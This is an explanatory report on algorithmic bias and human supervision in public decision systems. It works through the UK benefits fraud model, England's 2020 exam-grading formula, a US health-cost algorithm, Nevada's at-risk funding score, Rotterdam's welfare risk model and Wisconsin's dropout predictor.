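# Algorithmic bias and the loss of human supervision in AI-assisted decisions: what the evidence shows

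## What AI-assisted decisions, algorithmic bias and human supervision are

An AI-assisted decision system is software that produces a score, flag, rank or draft decision, which a person or organisation then uses to make a decision about someone. Benefit agencies use these systems to choose which claims to check, employers use them to sort applicants, and schools and universities use them to mark work or flag students. Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a system's errors or burdens fall on different groups of people. It can be unintentional, and it is not always unlawful. Human supervision, which laws often call human oversight, is people's actual ability to check, correct and stop a system, and their use of that ability in practice.

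Organisations usually respond to concerns about algorithmic bias by promising human supervision, meaning that a person makes the final decision. Whether this helps depends on what the person does, since they can reduce the system's bias, pass it on or add to it. This matters for a good deal of public-sector work. UK public bodies hold over 1,500 AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion, according to *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, though not all of that money necessarily goes to systems that help make decisions about people.

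### One request for money

People who claim Universal Credit, a UK welfare benefit, have to wait for their first payment but can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to make every claimant attend an appointment and prove their circumstances before it paid an advance. Now a model selects the requests that need closer checks. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a DWP entry in the government's register of algorithmic tools, describes most of the steps.

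The *target*, the quantity the model predicts, is whether an advance is fraudulent. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past advances, so "fraudulent" here means what those outcomes recorded as fraud. The *data* are details of the new claim, which the model receives when the request comes in. The model returns a *score*, the probability of fraud. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, requests that score above a *threshold* go to staff. Someone at DWP has to choose that threshold, and a lower one would catch more fraud but also stop more honest claimants.

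The *reviewer* is a DWP employee who looks at the available information and approves or declines the request. DWP does not show reviewers the score or tell them that a model picked the case, and it mixes in a control group of other requests. The *decision* covers only the advance. After a refusal, the claimant can ask again, and the underlying benefit claim is decided separately. An *appeal* follows the usual process for payment decisions.

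DWP calls the human decision its ultimate safeguard and states that the model makes no automated decisions. That seems right for refusals. But in the same register entry, DWP compares flagged requests with those it approves automatically, and no person chooses which requests get the extra check. Being flagged has a small effect even on claimants whom the reviewer then approves, who wait a median of one day longer.

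Two DWP statements leave room for a model that chooses whom staff look at, though the official wording can make this easy to miss. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and at what rates for different groups. DWP replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and gave no rates, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). A month later the department was testing a model to select Universal Credit claims for review and said staff would make all decisions, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported.

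### Rules, learned models and language models

The Advances model is a learned model, meaning that developers gave it past cases and a training procedure found the patterns that went with fraud. People can also write the rules themselves. England's exams regulator did something close to this in 2020, when it standardised grades with a formula based on schools' past results. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered most, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog. A strong student at a school with weak past results had little chance of getting a high grade under the formula.

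Algorithmic bias was documented as early as 1988, when the UK's Commission for Racial Equality found that a medical school's computer program for choosing interviewees was biased against women and applicants with non-European names. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, describes the case in its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), which also explains how learned models pick up bias from the past. A model trained on arrest records partly learns who gets arrested, which depends on where the police look.

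A language model is also a learned model, trained on enormous amounts of text, and organisations use it to summarise files, draft decisions or mark essays. People wrote most of that text, and the model can reproduce their prejudices. Anyone can read a written rule, but even experts struggle to interpret the billions of parameters in a large language model. An auditor can still test the model by changing one detail of an input, such as the applicant's name, and checking whether the output changes. That test is much harder to run reliably on a human official.

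### Bias and discrimination

Bias, as used here, is measurable. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's own fairness assessment, reports that in the year to March 2025 the Advances model was 2.27 times as likely to flag a request from a non-UK national as one from a UK national. Reviewers then refused flagged requests from the two groups at similar rates (a ratio of 0.97, a difference that chance could explain).

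Discrimination is a legal conclusion that a ratio alone cannot establish. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, *direct* discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. *Indirect* discrimination means applying the same policy to everyone when it disadvantages people who share such a characteristic, without adequate justification. The *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* gives the example of postcodes, which correlate with race. A model that uses them could discriminate indirectly, but an insurer might have good reasons to treat location as a risk. Some unfairness is also outside the scope of the law, since a system that marks people down for their accent may be biased without involving any protected characteristic.

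The Advances model has had one outside check on this point. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who live in the UK under the Brexit agreements, visited DWP and looked at classified material. According to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it came away assured that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". That counts against direct discrimination. It does not explain the 2.27, because a model without nationality among its inputs can still flag foreign nationals more often through claim details that go with being foreign. (DWP treats nationality as a non-protected characteristic in its assessment, although the Act's definition of race includes it.)

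### True flags, false flags and the base rate

The model can be right or wrong whether or not it flags a request. In an invented example, 10,000 people ask for an advance, 500 of the requests are fraudulent and the model flags 1,000 requests.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 (true flags) | 850 (false flags) | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 350 (missed cases) | 8,650 (correctly left alone) | 9,000 |
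| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group for whom the predicted thing is true, here 500 in 10,000, or 5%. Of the flagged requests, 15% are fraudulent, so a flagged request is three times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random. DWP reports a similar ratio, 2.9, for the real model. This ratio alone doesn't show how often flags are wrong. In the invented table, 85 of every 100 flagged requests are not fraudulent, but the share for the real model depends on the real base rate.

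Base rates also complicate comparisons between groups. If a second group has a base rate of 10%, and the model still catches 30% of fraud and wrongly flags about 9% of honest people, about 27% of its flags are right, compared with 15% for the first group. The difference arises only because fraud is more common in the second group. This is one reason why the formal measures of fairness can conflict.

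It also affects how to read the 2.27 ratio. If reviewers uphold flags equally often for both groups, the model's flags can be called equally reliable for both. But non-UK nationals still get at least 2.27 times as many false flags per thousand requests, even if every refusal was correct. An honest foreign claimant will probably care more about the false-flag rate. DWP judged the overall concern minimal but decided to retrain the model, partly to narrow the gaps by nationality and age.

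Whether a false flag or a missed case matters more depends on what happens after a flag. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that scores the words in claimants' messages for signs that someone is at risk of harm, so that staff can answer those messages sooner. Missing someone at risk could do far more harm than a false flag, which takes up a few minutes of staff attention.

### Supervision and two ways to fail at it

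The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Oversight can happen before the system goes live, when people choose the target and test the model. It can also happen during a decision, which the EDPS considers the most consequential stage because the reviewer can stop an output before it takes effect, or afterwards, through audits and appeals. DWP's model has oversight at all three stages, with governance checks during design, an employee reviewing each flagged request and a yearly fairness analysis.

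*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles for human supervisors. A human *in* the loop approves each decision, a human *on* the loop watches and steps in for exceptions, and a human *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A person can fill any of these roles without achieving anything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. This requires detectable errors, a reviewer able to detect them, and an intervention that works.

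Reviewers can rely on an algorithm too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. It includes following bad advice and overlooking a problem because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement even when the evidence clearly favours the algorithm. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes these as over-compliance and under-compliance, and cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance while social accountability reduced it. In the table's terms, a reviewer with automation bias refuses money to many of the 850 honest people, while one with algorithm aversion approves many of the 150 frauds.

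DWP hides the score from reviewers to try to prevent the first failure, which is sensible because reviewers cannot defer to a number they never see. Hiding the score does not address reviewers' own prejudices. The *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* lists human oversight among the ways bias enters a process, since people may apply their own biases, conscious or not, when they interpret an output. The Centre therefore wanted organisations to judge the whole process and not the algorithm alone.

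### What different kinds of evidence can show

An audit of outputs compares how often a system flags each group and how often those flags prove correct. It covers many real cases and can reveal unexpected problems. The UK Department for Work and Pensions found that claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but reviewers upheld flags for the older group only 0.58 times as often. The department conceded that the model was not working as well as it would expect for some age groups.

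But the value of such an audit depends on how it defines a correct flag. DWP counts a flag as correct if a reviewer refused the payment, so when the model and the reviewer are biased against the same group, a wrong flag is counted as correct. Age was also the only protected characteristic DWP could measure, because too few flagged claimants had answered the equality questions.

To show that a reviewer was wrong to defer to a machine, one has to know the right decision, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that many tasks, including fair hiring, have no agreed answer. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers can set the correct answer, plant errors and decide at random who gets which advice, which lets them isolate how the advice affects people's judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared future US Army officers with members of the public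 of similar age and education on an imaginary target-identification task, with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. It found some evidence that the future officers were better calibrated to the strengths and risks of AI. An imaginary task can't establish whether they would remain so in combat, or whether a caseworker would be well calibrated with forty files to clear by evening.

Field experiments also use random assignment, but in conditions closer to real work. The EDPS applies the term to a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to mitigate bias, some saw recommendations from a system not designed to do so, and others saw none. The professionals did not favour the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's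 interests before fairness. The study gives better evidence about reviewers than a student sample would, but it covers only two kinds of decision, and the result may not hold in a benefits office with different incentives.

Official inquiries can see evidence that outside researchers cannot, and can sometimes press departments to act. After Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised DWP for not doing enough to understand the impact of machine learning, the department committed to publishing analysis of bias in its systems, according to the legal charity Public Law Project. The IMA reviewed classified evidence and concluded that EU citizens with rights under the Brexit agreements face no increased risk of disadvantage from the Advances model. Readers cannot check this conclusion, because the evidence remains classified and DWP's published ratio groups all non-UK nationals together.

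Inquiries and news reports also tend to start after something has visibly gone wrong. *Algorithmic Accountability and Continuous Audit in High-Risk Public AI Systems* (2026), a review built on well-known cases, acknowledges that its selection leans towards documented failures. Such cases are good evidence of how supervision breaks down, but not of how often, because systems that work, or that fail without anyone noticing, rarely lead to an inquiry.

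## Checking what the system was built to predict

The Advances model predicts whether DWP's records will show an advance as fraudulent, which is close to, but not the same as, whether it is fraudulent. Most systems have a similar gap. Decisions are often about something nobody has measured directly, such as need, ability or honesty, but a model can only learn to predict a recorded variable, so developers choose one as a stand-in. If the stand-in understates what it represents more for one group than for another, the model will be unfair to that group even when it predicts the stand-in accurately.

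In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) distinguish the *ideal target*, the quantity that would best guide a decision, from the *actual target*, the variable a model predicts. A mismatch between the two can cause what they call label choice bias ("label" is the machine-learning term for the target). In their audits, this bias was far more common than the better-known problem of a model that has the right target but predicts it badly for groups with few cases in the training data.

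The usual tests don't catch a badly chosen target, because developers test a model by comparing its predictions with that same target. Some clinics, for example, use models to predict which patients will miss appointments. A clinic wants to know who will choose not to come, but its records also count patients who had no way of getting there. A model could predict missed appointments equally well for rich and poor patients and still penalise the poor for lacking transport. More data of the same kind would only make it better at predicting the wrong thing. To catch the problem, someone has to define the ideal target, find a separate measure of it, and compare the groups on that measure.

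### Health costs as a stand-in for health

The classic demonstration is by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They studied commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems wanted them to go to the patients with the greatest needs. The researchers had the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health, and it is rare to have all three for a commercial product. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

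The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the next year. It did not use race as an input, and its predictions were about equally good for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the software looks fair when judged on cost. But at the score where patients qualified for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3%.

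The gap arose because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poverty can make it hard to reach a doctor even with insurance, and Obermeyer and colleagues also point to evidence of mistrust and of doctors treating Black patients differently. The software correctly predicted this lower spending, so it gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

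They then trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each one predicted. The table shows who and what ended up in the top 3% of scores.

| Target | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
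| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of selected patients who were Black. The model also became better at finding ill patients and worse at finding expensive ones. Whether that makes it less accurate depends on the programme's purpose.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the prediction target to a combination of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This result comes from past data, so it doesn't measure how much extra care Black patients later received.

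Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, the company behind the software, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use much more than cost to select patients. Patients could indeed enrol without a high score, because the software referred those with middling scores to their doctors, who saw background information and considered whether to enrol them. The study found that 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but chance could easily explain the difference between 19.2% and 18.3%, so the doctors may have corrected none of it.

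### How England calculated exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to grade students. For each subject, it asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, since research suggests people are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades.

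The predicted grades were generous. They would have raised the share of A* grades at A level (the exams English students take at 18, which universities use to choose between applicants) from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Some schools were also more generous than others. Ofqual's main argument for adjusting the grades, and a serious one, was that students at the stricter schools would otherwise lose out.

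Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the method, which worked roughly like this for each subject at each school:

1. Ofqual took the grades that the school's students had achieved in the subject in recent years.
2. It used national data to estimate how students with different earlier results usually do. For A levels, the earlier results were GCSEs, which students take at 16. In Ofqual's worked example, 36.1% of students in the top tenth for earlier results got an A*, compared with 0.5% of those in the fifth tenth.
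3. It applied these national rates to the school's past students and to its current ones, to see how much better or worse the current class should do.
4. It adjusted the school's past results by that difference, which gave a predicted share of students for each grade.
5. It handed out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
6. It set grade boundaries nationally so that overall results matched a national prediction, which could move students who were close to a boundary.

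Steps 1 to 4 amount to a short formula, which Ofqual applied to each grade:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here *c* is the share of the school's past students who got that grade or better, *p* is the share that national rates predict for those past students, and *q* is the same prediction for the current class. The weight *r* is the proportion of past or current students, whichever is lower, whose earlier results Ofqual could find. *P* is the share of the current class who will get that grade or better.

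The formula does not include teachers' predicted grades. Ofqual made an exception for small classes, because no statistical model can reliably predict the results of a handful of students. It gave teachers' grades more weight if a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, on a measure that combined past and current entries.

A grade should describe what one student can do. The formula predicted how many students at each school would get each grade, and a student's own work affected their grade only through the ranking.

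### A strong student in a class of 20

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 students take a subject at a school where nobody has got an A* in the past three years and only 5% have got an A. This year's class has somewhat better GCSE results than earlier ones, and Ofqual can find those results for 90% of students, so *r* is 0.9.

| Grade or better | Past results (*c*) | Adjustment, in percentage points | Predicted share (*P*) | Students out of 20 | Teachers' predictions |
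|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +1.8 | 1.8% | 0 | 1 |
| A | 5% | +4.5 | 9.5% | 2 | 3 |
| B | 25% | +5.4 | 30.4% | 6 | 8 |
| C | 60% | +4.5 | 64.5% | 13 | 15 |
| D | 85% | +2.7 | 87.7% | 18 | 19 |
| E | 95% | +0.9 | 95.9% | 19 | 20 |

The best student in the class has excellent GCSE results, and her teachers predict an A*. But 1.8% of 20 students is about a third of a student, which rounds to none, so she gets an A. Her teachers have already ranked her first, so they can't do anything more to raise her grade. Her GCSE results help only a little, by slightly raising the predicted share of A*s for the whole class. If 10% of the school's past students had got an A*, she would have got one for the same work. Only the national adjustment in step 6 could still raise her grade.

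The teachers predict an E for the student at the bottom of the ranking. But a few students failed in earlier years, so the formula requires someone to fail this year too, and the bottom student gets the failing grade. In total, 8 of the 20 students get a lower grade than their teachers predicted.

About the same proportion of A-level grades were lowered nationally. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of calculated grades were the same as the teacher's prediction or within one grade of it, but that figure includes a student who misses a university place by one grade. Many of the lowered grades were probably right, because teachers had been generous and some students always have a bad day in the exam. The formula could not distinguish these students from the one in the example.

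The exception for small classes benefited the types of school that tended to have them. Small classes kept more of their teachers' generous predictions, and Ofqual acknowledged that results in some A-level subjects were much higher as a consequence. The exception made statistical sense, but it meant that Ofqual graded students in small classes by a more lenient method than everyone else.

Ofqual defended the method with an equality analysis. It tested the formula on 2019 data and checked whether predictions were less accurate for schools with more girls, more students with special educational needs, more students from poor families and so on. The effects were mostly tiny. One of the largest was in GCSE history, where an extra 10 percentage points of White students on free school meals was associated with a prediction 1.6 points too *high* at grade 4 or above. After calculating the 2020 grades,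 Ofqual also compared groups of individual students and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

This is decent evidence that the formula did not lower the average grades of large groups compared with earlier years. It is consistent with the EDPS's statement that disadvantaged students suffered most, if that means their grades fell furthest below their teachers' predictions. Ofqual's standard was that the process should neither widen nor narrow existing gaps, so a formula that reproduced them would meet it. A comparison of averages also can't detect the student in the example, because another student's lucky A* could offset the one she lost. Ofqual worried about such students, and its *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) describes a separate report on its attempts to identify those for whom the model might be unreliable.

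By then the calculated grades no longer had much effect. The process "did not command public confidence", according to Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, and the policy changed in August 2020. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that students received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated grade. The share of A and A* grades at A level rose from 25.2% in 2019 to 38.1%, according to Ofqual's *Grading GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2021* (2020). The change helped the student in the example, but it also brought back the original problem of some schools grading more generously than others.

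### Nevada's at-risk score

Nevada gives school districts extra money for students it considers at risk. It used to identify these students by family income, but switched to a machine-learning model in its 2023 education budget (New America, *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm*, 2024). The model belongs to Infinite Campus, whose record-keeping software every Nevada district uses. It takes about 75 facts about each student, including grades, attendance and behaviour, and returns a score from 50 to 150 for how likely the student is to graduate from high school on time. Schools elsewhere use these scores to find students who need individual attention, and Education Week (2024) noted that Nevada was using them differently.

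The label now brings in money for far fewer students than a broad measure of poverty would. In *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, an analysis for the state, Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025) counted 63,047 students who qualified in 2022/23. Their figures imply that roughly 150,000 would have qualified if the state had used enrolment in benefit programmes. Part of this difference comes from state law, which now defines at-risk students as the fifth of students who most need help to graduate, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*. Any measure would have excluded the other four-fifths, but the model determines which students make up the fifth.

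The at-risk label brings a school substantial extra funding. Tanner and colleagues report that in the 2025 fiscal year, each at-risk student added $3,294 to the basic $9,414, unless the school already received extra money for that student as an English learner or through special education.

The case for the switch is that money is short and should go to the students who need it most. Family income doesn't narrow the group much, because 82% of Nevada's students qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. The score also picks out many students who are struggling. Of the students it labels at risk, 60% were at the lowest level in English tests, compared with 26% of other students. The model labels 46% of Black students and 9% of White students as at risk, but this label brings help, so a high rate doesn't burden students as a high rate of fraud flags would.

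This evidence is weaker than it looks. Academic performance is one of the model's inputs, so at-risk students would have low test scores even if the model were poor at predicting graduation. Tanner and colleagues say that the score targets need more precisely *assuming* it is accurate, which they don't test. Their figures also imply that over 60% of the students at the lowest level in English don't have the label, because the unlabelled group is about four times as large. (Some of these students bring in money through the other programmes.)

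More fundamentally, a student's chance of graduating on time isn't the same as their need for money. A student from a poor family may be on course to graduate *because* the school has spent money on extra teaching. If the teaching works and the score rises, the school can lose the funding that paid for it. The health-care programme rested on a similar assumption, that the people at highest risk will benefit most from help. That may often be true, but a risk score can't show that it is.

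The label is also unstable. Between 2022/23 and 2023/24, 27% of the students who counted as at risk lost the label because their score changed. If the state had used enrolment in benefit programmes instead, 12% would have lost it. Washoe County's at-risk count fell by 36% in that year, a swing that makes it hard for a district to plan its staffing. Under the benefits measure, the count would have fallen by 7%. Clark County, which has most of the state's at-risk students, saw almost no change.

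Critics objected to both the narrower definition and the model's secrecy. In *A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada's Most Vulnerable Students*, the campaign group Educate Nevada Now accepted that the state might need to restrict eligibility temporarily but opposed doing so permanently. A Nevada Department of Education paper for the state's school funding commission had conceded that the company's method "lacks transparency", and a lawmaker later questioned the use of a secret algorithm.

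In December 2024 the State Board of Education asked for a closer look at the score, and Tanner and colleagues analyzed it in response. They advised the state to weigh precise targeting against stable budgets and to properly evaluate whether the support helps at-risk students. The funding commission received the findings in November 2025 in WestEd's *Nevada's At-risk Indicator* (2025).

### Questions to ask about a target

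An assessor should first establish what someone will do with the score and what they would ideally want to know before doing it. The assessor should then ask which variable the model predicts. The answer should name a column in a dataset and a time period. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* warns that the team using the software may instead answer "risk", which is not specific enough.

The next step is to check whether people with the same score have the same level of the ideal target, whatever group they belong to. This test revealed the flaw in the cost model. It requires a measure of the ideal target, and that measure may also be flawed. For example, a chronic illness appears in the records only if the patient has seen a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore checked blood pressure, blood sugar and other laboratory results as well as diagnoses. A finding is much harder to dismiss when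 several imperfect measures support it.

It also matters which mistakes are worse. The *Playbook* describes a hospital that was worried about how it prioritised emergency patients, using an index that partly depended on the resources each patient would probably use, which vary with race and insurance. As with DWP's model for urgent messages, a missed case was worse than a false alarm. The team asked doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, and found that the index caught these much better in White patients than in Black patients. For a programme with few places, a false alarm is more serious because it takes a place from someone else.

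Finally, an assessor can check who would be selected if the system predicted another reasonable target. If two equally defensible targets select very different people, choosing between them is a policy decision, and somebody should have to defend it openly.

Some warning signs are visible before any data analysis:

- The target records what an institution did, such as spending money or making an arrest, when the decision is about what a person needs or has done. An admissions score trained on past admissions has this problem.
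- Missing information counts as good news. A model that looks for high blood sugar may treat untested patients as healthy, when some of them have simply never managed to see a doctor.
- The target describes a group, such as a school, but the decision is about one person.
- The organisation bought the score for one purpose and now uses it for another.
- Successful help lowers the score and takes the help away.
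- The only evidence of fairness is that the model predicts its own target equally well for everyone.

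## Checking the data and the inputs

A model with a sensible target can still learn the wrong thing from its data. Developers train it on records of past cases, and those records depend on whom officials chose to look at, what they wrote down and when. An assessor needs to know how each record was created as well as what it contains.

### Records that follow past inspections

Suppose a benefits office pays 20,000 people in each of two groups, and 5% of claims in each group contain an error. Last year inspectors checked 1,000 people in group A and 3,000 in group B, perhaps because a manager distrusted group B's neighbourhood. The people they checked were typical of their groups.

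| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Inspections | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Errors found | 50 | 150 |
| Errors found per 100 people | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Errors found per 100 inspections | 5 | 5 |

What a model learns from this data depends on how its developers treat the 36,000 people nobody inspected. If they count them all as error-free, the model learns from the raw counts and wrongly rates group B as three times as risky. If they train it only on people whom inspectors checked, it learns from the error rate per inspection and correctly rates the groups as equally risky.

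Using the first model would not expose its mistake. If the office divides next year's 4,000 inspections in proportion to the errors found, it will again carry out 1,000 in group A and 3,000 in group B, and again find 50 and 150 errors. The new records would seem to confirm the model, but group B would have more errors only because it had more inspections. If the office instead inspects the 4,000 people with the highest scores, they could all come from group B. In that case it would find 200 errors there and none in group A, and a model trained on that year's counts would treat group A as having no errors. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's past outputs shape the data it later learns from.

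Dividing the number of errors found by the number of inspections gives a group's true error rate only if the people inspected are typical of their group. Suppose the true rate is 5% in both group A and group B. If inspectors check group A after tip-offs and find errors in 15% of cases, but check group B street by street and find errors in 5%, group A looks three times as risky as group B.

Random checks avoid this problem because everyone has the same chance of an inspection, whatever the neighbours suspect. A thousand random checks in each group would find about 50 errors in each. With only 200 checks per group, the office would expect 10 errors in each but could easily find 6 in one and 14 in the other by luck. Random checks find fewer errors than a good model would, and they don't correct for inspectors checking one group's papers more thoroughly. But without them an office learns very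 little about people whom nobody suspected. DWP's control group could provide this information for the Advances model, provided the department picks it at random.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 (2018, according to the city) to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to re-examine. The model ranked recipients by their estimated risk of having broken the rules, and each year the city selected about 1,000 people with the highest scores. Outsiders almost never get a model together with its source code and training data, but the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained all three. It got the model and code from the city, and the training data from a web file where officials had accidentally left it.

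The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, length of relationships, number of days in financial difficulty, and caseworkers' opinions, some of them about physical appearance. The training data covered people the city had already investigated, and the "fraud" label included honest mistakes.

Rotterdam had found some of these people through random samples and others through anonymous tips or "theme" investigations, which could target, for example, all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The training data therefore overrepresented people who had broken a rule. They made up about half of the data, compared with about 21% of people in the city's random checks. *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, a Gemeente.nu article for Dutch local officials, suggests that the city should have used data on all recipients. But the city had no results for people it had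 never examined, and counting them as honest would have mislabelled any who had broken a rule.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means about 32% of the people selected had broken a rule, compared with 21% under random selection, then about two-thirds of the people the model selected had done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the model's performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh, because Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) reports that between 2018 and 2021 the model led to more stopped benefits and repayment demands per investigation than random or themed selection did. Even so, the model beat chance only modestly, and it is unclear whether that justifies using 315 inputs about someone's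 private life.

### Groups with too few cases

People under 27 make up about 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so the model's training sample would have included about 880 of them if it had been representative, but it included only 52. With so few, a handful of unusual cases can determine what the model learns about the whole group.

This mattered because age had nearly three times the influence of the next most important input. When Lighthouse Reports changed only the recorded ages, the average score moved between 0.45 and 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. The model was built on very little evidence that young recipients break the rules more often, though they may.

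Random checks fix this slowly, since only about 70 in a thousand would reach people under 27. An office that wants reliable predictions for a small group has to sample that group more heavily and adjust for the oversampling when it trains the model. The extra checks burden that group, and it is awkward to ask young claimants to accept this for the sake of a fairer model.

### Inputs that stand in for ethnicity

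Rotterdam's benefit files don't record ethnic origin, so the model could not use it directly. But about 20 of the model's inputs concerned language, such as which language someone spoke and whether they had met the Dutch-language requirement for welfare recipients. These inputs can act as proxies for ethnic origin.

Lighthouse Reports tested the inputs in two ways. It compared the scores of real groups in the training data. To isolate the effect of a single input, it also made copies of the data, gave everyone in each copy the same value for that input, and compared the scores. People were 2.22 times as likely to get a high-risk score in the copy where everyone had poor Dutch as in the copy where everyone had good Dutch.

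The two tests can produce quite different results. Parents appeared in the high-risk group 1.7 times as often as expected from their share of the data, but changing everyone's record to that of a parent of one child gave a ratio of only 1.09. Most of the gap came from other inputs associated with being a parent. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only the recorded gender produced a gap of almost 0.02, so women's other characteristics partly offset the effect of the gender input.

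People in financial difficulty were more than twice as likely as others to get a high-risk score. Combining characteristics produced the largest gap. A fictional migrant mother was over five times as likely to get a high-risk score as a fictional single Dutch man. Some of these combinations may be rare among real recipients.

Lighthouse Reports did not have the outcomes of the investigations, so it could not calculate how often the model was wrong about each group. Its results show whom the model rated as suspicious, but not whether those ratings were wrong more often for migrants or for women. Some groups may actually have broken the rules more often.

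The city accepted the findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. It now considers the language inputs an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it notes that some people born in the Netherlands also struggle to read. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office, had already warned about using low literacy as a proxy. The developers had written code to check whether certain groups were over-represented among the highest scores, but the city never ran it.

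Rotterdam disputes how much harm selection did. The city described a re-examination as a periodic interview, not a fraud investigation, and said it made no difference whether the model or a random draw had selected someone (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023). That may be true of each interview, but it doesn't address the complaint that some groups had to attend more interviews. Lighthouse Reports found that some cases led to home visits, where investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

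By January 2023 Rotterdam was selecting people at random and planning a new model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a similar effort in Amsterdam. Rotterdam's new model would learn only from random checks, which is a real improvement. But a model can pick up accidental patterns in a random sample too, so the city was wrong to argue that a model trained this way is "by definition" more effective than random selection. The city did plan to test the model on cases it had held back, which would settle whether it was more effective.

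### Wisconsin's old data about new students

Even a representative sample goes out of date. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which the state launched in 2012, predicted whether middle school students would graduate from high school on time. Developers have to wait years to learn whether a 13-year-old graduates, so the model for eighth graders in 2020–21 learned from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16 (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*).

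The system used over 40 inputs, including attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test scores, family income, gender and race. The meaning of the test score input changed during the pandemic. Schools closed in March 2020 and students missed that year's state exams, so the state reused older results, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. For eighth graders in 2020–21, "last year's test score" was a score from sixth grade, and the model had no way to account for the difference.

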